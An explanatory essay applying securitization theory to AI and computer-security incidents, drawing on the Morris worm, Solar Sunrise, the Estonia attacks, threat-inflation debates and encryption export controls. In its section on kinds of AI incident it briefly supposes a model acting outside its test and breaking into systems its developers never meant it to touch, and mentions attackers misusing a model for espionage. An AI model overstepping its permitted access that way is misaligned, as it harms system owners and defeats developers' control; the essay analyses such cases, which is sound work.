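# How AI Safety Incidents Become National Security Emergencies, and Who Gains

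## What does it mean to securitize an incident, and how can one tell that it has happened?

An issue is securitized when people come to accept it as a threat to survival, and therefore accept measures against it that lie outside normal politics. International relations researchers in Copenhagen developed the idea from the late 1980s onwards, and other scholars have since used it to study migration, disease, the environment and computer networks.

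Officials, companies and journalists now often discuss artificial intelligence in security terms, especially when the subject is computer attacks. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers had used its model, and further incidents and warnings followed in 2026. Each raises three separate questions: whether the danger is real, how people describe it, and who benefits from the description. Securitization theory mainly addresses how people describe the danger. It helps somewhat in explaining who benefits, but hardly at all in judging how large the danger is.

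### The Copenhagen School's theory

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They and their colleagues are known as the Copenhagen School, after the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. In the 1990s many people in the field wanted to extend the idea of security beyond armies and borders to poverty, human rights and the environment. According to Critical Legal Thinking's explainer *Key Concept* (2025), the Copenhagen School had misgivings because calling an issue a security matter tends to put the state in charge and can license responses outside the control of law and ordinary politics. They therefore kept the old, narrow meaning of security as a matter of survival, and studied how an issue acquires that status.

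The main tool of securitization theory comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that people sometimes do things by speaking. For example, people marry by saying "I do" and name a ship by announcing its name. Philosophers call such utterances speech acts. Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that saying "security" is also a speech act, by which a representative of the state claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to block some development.

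In securitization, a speaker, usually someone with authority such as a minister or a general, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something, called the referent object. The referent object is most often the state, but speakers have also named the economy, a religious community or a local species. The audience is the people whose acceptance the speaker needs, such as legislators, officials, allies or voters. The speaker asks for an exceptional measure, which bypasses the ordinary rules of debate, disclosure or legal process in the name of security. Familiar examples are war, mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

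Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed public issues on a scale, starting with those the state leaves alone. Political issues are in the middle, and governments handle them through public policy, with budgets, argument and compromise. Securitized issues are at the far end, and officials handle them quickly and sometimes in breach of normal rules. An issue's place on the scale need not match the harm it does. As Critical Legal Thinking points out, road accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do, yet governments used terrorism to justify wars and large surveillance programmes after September 2001.

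A speaker who presents an issue as a threat to survival makes a securitizing move, which succeeds only if the audience accepts it. The 1998 book sets a demanding standard for success, requiring that the argument make "an audience tolerate violations of rules that would otherwise have to be obeyed". A frightening speech that gets wide press coverage still fails if it doesn't change anyone's mind about the rules.

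Securitizing moves sometimes fail, and Wæver's main example is Eastern Europe. During the Cold War, the ruling parties there could treat almost any contact with the West as a danger to the state, and act accordingly. West German politicians such as Willy Brandt tried to remove this excuse by first accepting the existing order, so that trade, travel and human rights could gradually become ordinary business. The theory's term for this return to ordinary debate is desecuritization. In 1989 the move stopped working altogether, because in the final crisis nobody at the top was willing to issue the call to order.

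### Why acceptance is hard to see

The theory depends heavily on the audience, and critics have complained for years that its founders said too little about it. Stritzel (2007) found internal tensions and vagueness in the school's attempts to build a fuller theory. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, collects similar objections and quotes Wæver's own concession that the term "audience" needs a better definition. Nicole Jackson, whose work the review discusses, proposed treating a change in policy as the sign that a securitizing move has succeeded. That is a sensible start, but policies change by degrees, and nobody has fixed how large a change must be to count.

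Securitization also usually involves more than one audience. Paul Roe's study of Britain's 2003 decision to invade Iraq, summarised in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, distinguishes moral support from formal support. Tony Blair, then prime minister, failed to win the public's moral support for the war but won Parliament's formal agreement, and the invasion went ahead. The review uses the term "enabling audience" for the audience that finally empowers someone to act.

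Opinion polls and headlines about an AI incident are easy to collect, but they may have little to do with whether an emergency measure follows. If an existing law lets a single official restrict a product, the enabling audience could be that official and a few advisers. A securitizing move could then succeed almost unnoticed, even if a much more public one aimed at voters failed.

Another group of scholars, often called the Paris School, doubts that speeches are the right place to look. Didier Bigo, a leading member, studied police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, and argued that their daily routines lead them to group migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together as security problems. For this school, the tools officials use matter as much as their words. *‘Securitization’ revisited* cites Thierry Balzacq's work on the European Union's shared databases, which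 turned some of their users into security professionals. It also cites Tugba Basaran's work on the airport waiting zones where states hold travellers, which governments created through ordinary laws without needing to declare an emergency.

For AI, the Paris School's point means looking at reporting channels, standing meetings between companies and intelligence agencies, and lists of approved users. These can make a technology a security matter without anyone giving a speech. But if every routine counts as securitization, the word no longer distinguishes one thing from another. Wæver had already made a similar complaint about scholars who extended security to every human need, and so left the concept "emptied of content". A workable compromise is to keep the bypassed rule as the mark of securitization and record the routines alongside it, since routines often remain after an emergency ends.

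### Three patterns in computer security

The Copenhagen School at first gave computers little place in its theory. The 1998 book mentions the Pentagon's warnings about hackers as an attempted securitization, but dismisses the attempt because it had "no cascading effects on other security issues". Hansen and Nissenbaum, in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009), replied that this judgement was out of date. President Clinton had set up a commission on critical infrastructure in 1996, President Bush had issued a national strategy for cyberspace in 2003, and a NATO-backed cyber defence centre had opened in Estonia in 2008, a year after attacks on Estonian websites.

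Hansen and Nissenbaum also explained that a computer network is a poor referent object, because few people care whether a network survives for its own sake. Speakers therefore tie the network to things people do care about, such as the economy, the state or society. Hansen and Nissenbaum then described three patterns that are especially pronounced in talk about cyber security.

Hypersecuritization is securitization built on scenarios of instant, cascading disaster that have not yet happened. The scenario for a 1996 exercise by the research organisation RAND, for example, had Russians looting Western banks electronically, viruses crashing trains and planes, power failing at airbases and cash machines breaking down. Speakers in the 1990s borrowed the analogy of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" because cybersecurity had no disaster of its own to cite, whereas people who warned of nuclear war could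 cite Hiroshima. Without a precedent, sceptics can accuse the speaker of exaggerating, and the speaker can answer that nobody can prove the disaster impossible.

Buzan, who introduced the term "hypersecuritization," defined it as a tendency to exaggerate threats and overreact to them. Hansen and Nissenbaum removed exaggeration from the definition, because an observer would have to know a threat's true size to call it exaggerated. Under their definition, a scenario can be hypersecuritizing and also correct.

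The second pattern, everyday security practice, connects the grand scenario to ordinary life. A story about foreign hackers emptying the banks sounds more credible to someone whose own credit card number has been stolen. In June 2007 a server failure at the Danish Medicines Agency left 20,000 people without their prescriptions, which showed how much even people without a computer depend on computers. In this pattern, individuals are also treated as partners in defence, and blamed for endangering everyone else if they are careless. The 2003 US cybersecurity strategy made each user responsible for securing a part of cyberspace, and FBI officials even suggested licences for computer owners.

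In technification, speakers present an issue as a technical matter for experts, and so as politically neutral. The 2003 strategy, for example, combined its warnings with a promise of computer systems as dependable as the electric light, although computer scientists regarded some insecurity as inherent in the machines. If insecurity is an engineering problem, a legislature has little to debate. Hansen and Nissenbaum warned against mistaking technification for desecuritization. An issue that passes from generals to engineers may no longer be treated as an emergency, but it has not returned to public debate. Secrecy makes that debate harder still, because companies and armed forces withhold much of the evidence outsiders need to follow the experts' disagreements.

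### A securitized danger may be real

Calling an issue securitized describes how people have come to treat it, and doesn't imply that the danger is false. The theory's critical tone makes this easy to misread, and some people who use the theory write as though exposing the rhetoric showed that there was no threat.

Lacy and Prince, in *Securitization and the Global Politics of Cybersecurity*, agree that challenging inflated threats is the first task. But they note that several events since 2009 have resembled the earlier warnings, among them the hacking of Ukrainian power grids and the theft from Bangladesh's central bank. They add that experts, who can lend authority to an exaggerated scenario, can also overlook a real one. Borrowing a phrase from the sociologist Ulrich Beck, they ask whether governments, managers and researchers practise "organized irresponsibility", settling among themselves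 what counts as safe. An analyst who looks only for exaggerated threats would miss the ones that experts have wrongly dismissed.

Some scholars even want more securitization in certain cases. Critical Legal Thinking mentions the argument that only security language could mobilise enough resources against a crisis as dire as climate change. The argument may be wrong, but it would make no sense if "securitized" meant "imaginary".

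Threat inflation means describing a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. It is a separate charge from securitization, and proving it requires evidence about the danger itself. Wæver thought it unavoidable that the people who run a political order can use the security label for "self-serving purposes". But a company or a ministry can also benefit from a true warning, so showing that it benefited doesn't show that it exaggerated the danger.

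### Three kinds of AI incident

The phrase "AI cyber incident" covers events that share little beyond the technology, and the language of security fits some of them much better than others.

In the most familiar kind of incident, spies or criminals misuse a model against a target, using it to write malicious code, search for weak points or work faster. Anthropic's disclosure of November 2025 concerned an incident of this kind. The traditional language of attack and defence fits fairly well because there is a human enemy with intentions. The factual disputes are about who the attackers were and how much the model added to what they could have done without it.

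A model may also act outside its test and break into systems that its developers never meant it to touch. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, raises this possibility. Such a breach can happen without anyone intending it. Wæver discussed a similar difficulty with pollution, which mostly does harm that nobody intends. He wrote that the lack of intent does not make such threats less serious, but does take them out of the contest of wills around which states have built their idea of security. A speaker who wants to securitize the event therefore has to find an enemy, either by attributing a will to the model itself or by stressing what a hostile state could do with the same ability. The alternative is to talk of accidents, negligence and engineering standards, which leads towards regulators and courts.

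Finally, a company may announce that its model can find or exploit flaws in important software, even though no attack has taken place, and may restrict access to the model for that reason. The announcement lends itself to hypersecuritization because the harm is entirely in the future, and to technification because the company holds most of the evidence and employs many of the people able to judge it. The company is then both the speaker and the expert, and it sells the product under discussion. The announcement may still be right, but outside confirmation matters more here than in a case where a victim can show the damage.

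Speakers often treat evidence of one kind of incident as evidence of another. An espionage campaign shows that spies find a model useful, but it is little evidence of whether models escape their tests. Likewise, a successful test of hacking ability does not establish that any attacker has used that ability.

### Measuring the language of threat and risk

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) tried to quantify how American institutions talk about AI, mainly by distinguishing threat-based from risk-based framing. A speaker using threat-based framing names an enemy and calls for emergency action in the name of survival. A speaker using risk-based framing describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for continuing precautions, such as monitoring and safety margins. Both differ from normal politics, where governments trade one good against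 another and accept compromises.

The two researchers chose 25 texts from three groups of speakers: government bodies, technical organisations and independent experts, and the press (CNN and the *New York Times*). They marked passages with 30 codes, each standing for a theme, and counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times and "threat" 383 times. The pairings are more informative than the totals. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times, with "threat" 7 times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times.

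Their clearest contrast is between President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress. The table gives the share of all codings in each document.

| Code | Executive order, 2023 | Commission report, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |

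In the order, "risk" alone accounted for 42.24% of the codings. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read the order as mainly risk-based and the commission's report as threat-based, and they attribute the difference to the institutions' mandates. A security commission looks for adversaries, while a White House that has to direct many departments writes about management. They also consider whether party politics explains the difference, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and the risk-based ones from Biden's. But they rightly call the evidence inconclusive, because Trump's 2019 executive order stressed protecting America's technological lead, while his 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government was closer to the language of risk.

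Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, contained no relevant security language and so fitted neither framing. Most of the technical organisations spoke of dangers to humanity as a whole, a framing scholars call macrosecuritization.

The corpus is too small to support strong conclusions. Its 25 texts are divided among three groups of speakers and two administrations, which leaves only a few in each category, and the main comparison rests on one document on each side. An executive order directs agencies to write rules, so it will naturally mention regulation often, while a commission on national security will naturally mention the armed forces. Some of the gap in the table must therefore come from the type of document rather than from how the writers saw the danger. The codes are also imprecise. "Militarization" appeared with "risk" 27 times and with "threat" only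 11 times, so the word "risk" by itself does not identify risk-based framing.

Researchers can identify securitizing moves and sort them by type by counting words in speeches and reports. But word counts measure only what speakers said, so even a larger sample would not show that any audience accepted those moves or that any rule was set aside.

### A five-point test

To tell whether an incident has been securitized, one has to trace it from what people said about it to what they did in response. Checking five points is enough in most cases.

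1. **Claim.** Who said that what would happen, and how soon? "The model found a flaw in this program" is a report. "The banks will fail unless the government acts this month" is a securitizing move.
2. **Referent object.** What did the speaker say was in danger? A company's servers are rarely enough, so the thing to look for is the link to the state, the economy or humanity.
3. **Audience.** Whose agreement did the speaker need, and what shows that they gave it? A vote, a signature or a budget line is better evidence than press coverage.
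4. **Measure.** What did anyone actually do as a result?
5. **Rule bypassed.** Which ordinary rule of debate, disclosure or legal process did that action set aside?

An incident that meets only the first two points is a securitizing move whose result is unknown. If an audience agreed and acted but bypassed no rule, the outcome is regulation, however alarming the speeches were. Only an incident that meets all five points has been securitized in the full sense. How dangerous the incident really was is a separate question that needs its own evidence, because an incident at any stage of the list may have been very dangerous or hardly dangerous at all.

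The last point causes the most argument, as Biden's 2023 executive order on AI illustrates. The order described pressing security risks in biotechnology, cyber security and critical infrastructure, and said national security was in danger. It required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard this requirement as normal politics, because makers of medicines and aircraft have similar duties. They think the government would probably need securitization before it could register, monitor and control every powerful model. A critic could reply that the reporting requirement was already a shortcut, because the president imposed it by order without a new vote in Congress. Whether it was depends on what one takes the ordinary procedure to be, which has to be established for each case before anyone can say that an emergency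 displaced it.

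## How did earlier computer attacks become matters of national security?

Between the late 1980s and the late 1990s, American officials came to see attacks on computers as a matter of national security. The attacks of those years did little lasting damage, but officials worried about what a determined enemy could have done through the same weaknesses. After the major scares, they set up new offices or gave existing agencies new duties. They seldom set aside ordinary legal rules to do this, so most of these episodes fall short of full securitization.

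### The Morris worm and the first emergency team

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, onto the internet. The internet then linked about 60,000 machines, mostly at universities and research laboratories. The worm got in through flaws in common software and by guessing weak passwords. It made so many copies of itself that machines slowed down or stopped.

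Newspapers reported that the worm had infected 6,000 computers, a number people still repeat. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, traced the number to an estimate that a tenth of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected. Others had applied that share to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 infections more likely, and estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm destroyed no files and stole no data, but computer experts told GAO that with a few changes it could have erased files, or altered them unnoticed for weeks.

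Six days after the outbreak, more than 75 researchers and officials met at the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA). Their first recommendation, according to the Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), was a coordination centre that "might evolve into a national level command center" for government and private networks. They also wanted a single government office to deal with the press. But they acknowledged that an "old boy network" of university programmers, not government staff, had analysed the worm and removed it.

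The body that emerged was more modest. William Scherlis of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), who had helped coordinate the response for 72 hours, proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team". According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), a senior DARPA official settled the matter with the head of a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University only twelve days after the outbreak. DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team in December. The Pentagon paid for the team, but it could not give anyone orders. Its job was to put experts in touch with each other and distribute repairs because, as DARPA noted, no single organisation could hold all the necessary expertise.

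The response to the worm followed existing rules. A recent law had made the NSA responsible for classified computer systems and a civilian standards agency responsible for the rest, and participants in the November meeting stated that their recommendations had to respect that division. Morris was convicted in 1990 under an existing computer crime law. The worm became a problem for specialists, who had a military sponsor's support.

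### Keyboards, bombs and Pearl Harbor

The language grew more warlike in 1991, when a board of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published *Computers at Risk*. As Hansen and Nissenbaum recount, the board's members wrote that a future terrorist might do "more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". They admitted that no major attack had happened, but thought the country's luck would soon run out. They also complained that people outside the profession found the danger hard to picture because few of them had ever been affected by a computer security incident.

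In the National Academies' report, *Appendix C Emergency Response Teams* lists several round-the-clock teams that organisations had set up after the worm. The warning is harder to connect to any new power. In 2002 the same board complained, in a report subtitled *Pay Now or Pay Later*, that little had changed in practice.

Comparisons with Pearl Harbor also date from 1991, according to C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019). Twenty years later, Leon Panetta, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the next Pearl Harbor could well be a cyber attack. The comparison suggests a surprise attack by a foreign enemy on a country that ignored the warning signs. Speakers can therefore use it to demand preparation without having to show that anyone is planning an attack.

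In *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson (2011) traces how the feared attacker in the American debate changed from foreign spies in the 1980s to terrorists in the 1990s, hostile states in early 2001, terrorists again after September of that year, and Saddam Hussein's Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Critics took these changes as a sign that the people warning of attacks had little evidence about any particular attacker. A defender could answer that the computers were vulnerable to anyone, but that is a stronger argument for better engineering than for preparing for a particular war.

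### Solar Sunrise

In 1997 the US government held an unannounced exercise, Eligible Receiver, to test how it would handle an attack on its networks. The exercise exposed poor warning systems and confusion over who was in charge. In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 Defense Department systems through a flaw in the Solaris operating system, in a case investigators called Solar Sunrise.

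The attack looked like an act of war because it came as the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Persian Gulf in a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. Declassified files cited by the National Security Archive (2023) show that the intruders had also passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of the few gateways into Iraq. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, called it the "most organized and systematic" attack the Pentagon had yet seen. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, he told President Clinton that these might be the first shots of a real cyber war, perhaps fired by Iraq.

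The intruders were two 16-year-olds from Cloverdale, a small town in California, and an older Israeli teenager who guided them. They reached no classified systems, but they entered some that handled logistics and accounts, which the armed forces need to move troops. Asked why he did it, one of the boys replied, "It's the power, dude." *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998), an article from the Pentagon's news service, reported that the FBI had arrested the two Californians. According to a press report from the time, held in the National Security Archive, agents took their equipment but did not arrest them because they were minors.

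Hamre later said that within about a week his staff thought hackers were the most likely culprits, but the overseas link kept them unsure. The alarm continued after the teenagers were found. In March, Hamre toured five European countries to warn NATO allies that the same could happen to them. The argument was that if children could do this, a hostile state could do far more. This was a fair inference about the Pentagon's defences, but not evidence that a state intended to attack. Officials could have argued for the threat whoever the culprit was, because even a teenager's success showed how easy an attack would be, while an Iraqi hacker would have been direct proof.

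In May 1998 Clinton signed a directive that authorised the FBI to turn a small unit into the National Infrastructure Protection Center, which would warn of attacks on vital systems and investigate them. By October 1999 the centre had 79 FBI employees and 28 people from other agencies. Michael Vatis, its first director, recalled that officials were already setting it up in February 1998, during the Solar Sunrise intrusions. In December 1998 the Pentagon set up its first joint cyber command, which the National Security Archive links mainly to Eligible Receiver. Solar Sunrise therefore added urgency to plans that officials already had.

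Even at the height of the scare, investigators still had to follow the ordinary legal rules for gathering evidence. The FBI reminded them in a memo that they needed "specific and articulable facts" to obtain a court order for communications records. When a civilian offered to help, an Air Force agent declined to take any passwords and made clear that cooperation was voluntary.

### Estonia, 2007

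The attacks on Estonia grew out of a dispute over a statue commemorating Soviet soldiers of the Second World War. In April 2007 the Estonian government decided to move it from the centre of Tallinn, the capital, to a military cemetery. Many ethnic Estonians saw the statue as a relic of Soviet occupation, while many in the Russian-speaking minority saw its removal as an attack on their place in the country. Protests left one person dead and 100 injured, and police arrested 1,300.

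The conflict then moved online, where attackers flooded Estonian websites with more requests than the servers could handle, a method called a distributed denial-of-service attack. Over several weeks in April and May, they brought down the sites of the president, parliament, government agencies, news media and the two largest banks. They also posted a false apology in the prime minister's name and added a Hitler moustache to his photograph.

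Estonian leaders described the website failures as a threat to the nation. The defence minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, spoke of a national security situation. Another official called it a kind of terrorism, and a government adviser said it was an attempt to send the country back to the Stone Age. Ene Ergma, the speaker of parliament, compared it to a nuclear explosion. Because Estonians already did much of their banking and public business online, and took pride in it, officials could present the failures as an attack on the economy, daily life and independence from Russia. The *New York Times* called the episode "the first real war in cyberspace".

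Estonia needed its allies' agreement to invoke Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, which commits members to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The allies did not agree, and Aaviksoo complained that NATO "does not define cyber-attacks as a clear military action". NATO, the European Union and the Pentagon did send technical teams. Over the following year NATO adopted a cyber defence policy, created an authority to manage it and backed the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn. It also widened its task from protecting its own encrypted communications to helping protect its members' open networks.

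Hansen and Nissenbaum call the result a partial success. The world's press accepted the label of war, and new institutions followed, but the Estonians could not persuade NATO, which alone could have invoked Article 5. One obstacle was proving who was behind the attacks. Officials said they had traced some of the first ones to internet addresses in the Russian president's administration. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that hackers could have misused the addresses. Later attacks came through hijacked computers in about 50 countries, which made them even harder to trace.

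The other obstacle was the lack of damage. The attackers did not reach the systems that control electricity, energy or traffic, and the closure of a bank's online service for an hour is hard to present as war damage. Lawson notes that a scientist at the new Tallinn centre later described the immediate effects as "minimal" or "nonexistent".

Hansen and Nissenbaum think the Estonians persuaded people abroad to the extent they did because fifteen years of disaster scenarios had prepared those people to see the attacks as a small sample of something worse. Calling the hackers terrorists also connected the case to the American war on terror. But the label pushed the grievances of Russian-speaking Estonians largely out of international coverage and turned the dispute into a job for computer experts. NATO's members later moved towards the Estonian view, agreeing at their 2014 summit in Wales that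 a cyber attack could, in principle, trigger Article 5.

### Were the warnings inflated?

By 2010, Americans were warning of attacks much worse than the incidents that had prompted the warnings. In the bestseller *Cyber War*, former White House adviser Richard Clarke and Robert Knake imagined an attack that within fifteen minutes would crash trains and aircraft, release clouds of chlorine, black out the country and kill several thousand people.

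In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) reviewed the evidence for claims about the danger of computer attacks and found little that the public could check. Clarke and Knake had suggested that a computer worm contributed to the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, but an American and Canadian task force had ruled that out. Clarke and Knake also blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil, which Brazilian investigators had traced to soot and dust on power line insulators. Most of the pair's verifiable cases were attacks like those on Estonia, which they themselves considered primitive.

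A think-tank commission that wanted the government to regulate cyberspace stressed that outsiders probed Pentagon computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. Brito and Watkins compared these probes to people trying doorknobs.

Claims also gained authority through repetition. In April 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed intelligence officials, that foreign spies had penetrated the electricity grid. Three months later the chairwoman of a House subcommittee quoted the article at a hearing as evidence that the grid was compromised. Brito and Watkins saw the same pattern in the run-up to the Iraq war, when Vice President Cheney supported his case with a newspaper story that his own administration had supplied. Repetition can make one unverified claim look like two independent ones, even if neither the reporter nor the legislator lies.

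Lawson granted, for the sake of argument, that hackers could wreck the power grid, and asked whether society would then collapse. Military theorists of the 1920s had wrongly expected bombing to paralyse industrial countries almost at once because those countries depended so heavily on connected systems. Research on disasters also does not support the idea that society breaks down when infrastructure fails. Lawson concluded that talk of "cyber-doom" pushes governments towards military and centralised control, when they would do better to help communities and companies recover quickly.

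Both papers came from people working with the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University known for its scepticism about regulation. That is no reason to dismiss them, but readers who discount a contractor's warning because of who pays for it should be equally careful here. Brito and Watkins at least said what would change their minds. They accepted Stuxnet, the worm discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, as a verifiable threat because outside experts could examine its code. They thought it showed that such weapons were possible, but not how likely anyone was to use one against a power grid.

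The security specialist Jeremy Epstein replied in *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He conceded that defence contractors were chasing money and that the government classified too much, but noted that researchers had described the weaknesses long before the contractors arrived. He thought it unreasonable to demand public figures before acting, since nobody demands a public count of foreign spies before funding the CIA. He also argued that an enemy can deliberately cause anything that can happen by accident. That last argument shows that a deliberate blackout is possible but not how often to expect one, which was the point in dispute.

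Later events supported part of the warnings and showed that Estonia had been a poor guide to how much damage computer attacks could do. In June 2017 attackers hid a destructive program, NotPetya, in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world within hours, stopping port terminals run by the shipping company Maersk and disrupting production at the drug maker Merck. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion.

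Still, NotPetya differed from the disaster in *Cyber War*. Most of the harm outside Ukraine was a by-product of a conflict there, and the companies rebuilt their systems without a wider breakdown, much as Lawson would have expected. The Pearl Harbor scenario also seems to have drawn attention away from other dangers. Lawson and Middleton (2019), in *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, studied how people used the scenario up to the 2016 presidential election, when Russian hackers interfered in American politics but did not attack infrastructure. They report that many people have since blamed the fixation on catastrophe for misframing the threat.

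### Budgets, contracts and jobs

Brito and Watkins argued that a "cyber-industrial complex" was forming, similar to the military-industrial complex that President Eisenhower warned about in 1961. In their account, contractors and agencies gain a great deal from each increase in spending, so they have a reason to make the threat sound as large as possible, while each taxpayer loses too little to object. Their Cold War example is the supposed missile gap around 1960. The Air Force, which wanted money for more missiles, said the Soviet Union had 500 to 1,000 long-range missiles, while the CIA estimated 50.

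Analysts expected the US federal government to be spending $10.5 billion a year on information security by 2015, and the Pentagon asked for more than $3.2 billion for 2012. Lockheed Martin, Boeing and other arms manufacturers had opened cybersecurity divisions, partly to protect themselves against cuts elsewhere in the defence budget. Mike McConnell, a former head of the NSA, was a vice president of Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the ten largest federal contractors for information technology, when he told the public that the United States was losing a cyber war.

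Local politicians also competed for cybersecurity jobs. In 2008 communities in 18 states tried to attract the headquarters of a planned Air Force cyber command, which promised at least 10,000 jobs. Bossier City in Louisiana built an $11 million "cyber fortress" with a moat. US Cyber Command, a separate body covering all the armed services, was founded in 2010, and the Pentagon placed it beside the NSA at Fort Meade in Maryland. The governor of Maryland expected it to bring more than 21,000 military and civilian jobs. Brito and Watkins conflate its founding with the 2008 contest.

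Mok (2017), in *Cyber Threat or Cyber Threat Inflation?*, counted more than 90 cybersecurity bills in Congress within two years. President Obama proposed raising the cyber defence budget by 35 per cent, to $19 billion for 2017. A Cato Institute commentary calls the defence act for 2021 the most significant cybersecurity legislation up to that time. The act increased funding for cyber operations and for "threat hunting", the search for intruders already inside a network.

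These figures show who stood to gain, but not how much of the gain came from exaggeration. Several are forecasts, requests or a politician's promises rather than actual spending. Attacks also became more frequent and costly over the same period, so budgets would probably have risen even if everyone had described the danger accurately.

### The bill that failed in 2012

Warnings about computer attacks did not always lead to new laws. In May 2011 the Obama administration proposed a law to protect the computer systems behind vital services such as electricity and water. Two senators, the independent Joe Lieberman and the Republican Susan Collins, sponsored the Senate's version, the Cybersecurity Act of 2012. Defence and intelligence officials supported it with grave warnings. Legislators agreed that the country needed a law, according to Congressional Digest, but they disagreed about privacy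 and about how much authority the government should have over private companies.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, fought the bill hard. The bill would originally have required companies that ran vital systems to meet security standards. Lieberman and Collins made the standards voluntary, but a speaker on the Democratic side complained that this was "still not good enough" for the Chamber (Congressional Record, 2012). ZwillGen's *Cybersecurity Legislation Fails in the Senate* (2012) reports that a motion to end debate on the bill failed in August, mostly on party lines. The vote was 52 to 46, and the motion needed 60 votes to pass.

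A second attempt in November failed by a wider margin, 51 votes to 47, although Panetta, by then defense secretary, had appealed for the bill. The Hill's *Senate votes down Lieberman, Collins Cybersecurity Act a second time* attributes the Republicans' opposition in August to fear of burdensome new rules. Republicans also accused Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, of forcing the bill through without letting senators freely propose amendments, according to the Benton Institute's *Senate votes down Cybersecurity Act a second time*.

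Not every account blamed the Chamber alone. *What happened to the cybersecurity bill* (2012), a commentary in Open Legal Blog Archive, blamed Senator John McCain, who had rallied the opposition and then failed to deliver a compromise. It held Obama about as responsible as the Senate Republicans. The House had meanwhile passed a narrower bill on sharing threat information, with considerable Democratic support.

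Most senators could accept that the danger was serious and still reject the bill's security standards. A new command or a larger budget spreads its cost over all taxpayers and brings jobs to particular states, whereas security standards put the cost on companies that know what they will pay and have lobbyists to object. Under the Senate's normal procedure, 41 members can also block almost any bill, and the warnings persuaded too few opponents to let this one proceed.

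Lieberman had warned his colleagues that Obama would act if they did not. In February 2013 Obama used an executive order to direct the government's standards agency to draw up a voluntary security framework for vital industries. In December 2015 Congress passed a law that protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about threats, but did not require them to share it.

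## Why did security arguments about encryption win some fights and lose others?

The security standards that senators blocked in 2012 would have pushed companies to protect their systems better. In disputes over encryption, however, American and British officials have often asked companies to sell weaker protection, or to keep a way around it, so that spies and police could still read what people wrote. The officials cited real problems, but the strength of their case did not determine how long they got what they wanted.

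Encryption scrambles a message using a secret number, called a key, and only someone with the right key can unscramble it. The key's length, measured in bits, determines how many guesses an eavesdropper might need, and each extra bit doubles that number. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. An 80-bit key has about a trillion times as many. Under key escrow, someone other than the user holds a copy of the key, or the means to recover it, and gives it to investigators who have legal authority to read the message.

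### Encryption as a weapon

In the early 1990s the US government regulated encryption under the same laws as rocket launchers. Americans could encrypt whatever they liked at home, but companies needed a State Department licence to sell encryption products abroad, and programmers needed one to offer free encryption software for download. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the cryptographer Matt Blaze (2011) recalls that the government made clear it would never license the export of encryption it could not break.

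The intelligence agencies had a real interest to protect, because they had long relied on reading foreign communications. A State Department official warned in a court statement that foreign armed forces, terrorists and drug smugglers could use exported encryption products to hide their communications.

The controls also affected people the government did not want to spy on. Netscape offered its web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and 40-bit keys elsewhere, and in 1995 a French researcher broke the weaker version in eight days using idle computers. Other companies left out strong encryption altogether. Blaze points out that engineers were designing the web's basic technology in those years, and that the results have affected everyone since.

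In November 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department, which would use export controls on AI models thirty years later. In *Memorandum on Encryption Export Policy*, Clinton (1996) still described encryption abroad as a danger to national security and citizens' safety. But he also gave economic reasons for the move, citing the importance of the encryption market and the growing number of people who used the products for legitimate privacy.

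The legal basis was a national emergency, though no crisis over encryption had prompted it. The president had declared it to keep export controls in force when the main export control law expired in August 1994, as he reminded Congress in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Encryption Products Export Controls* (1996).

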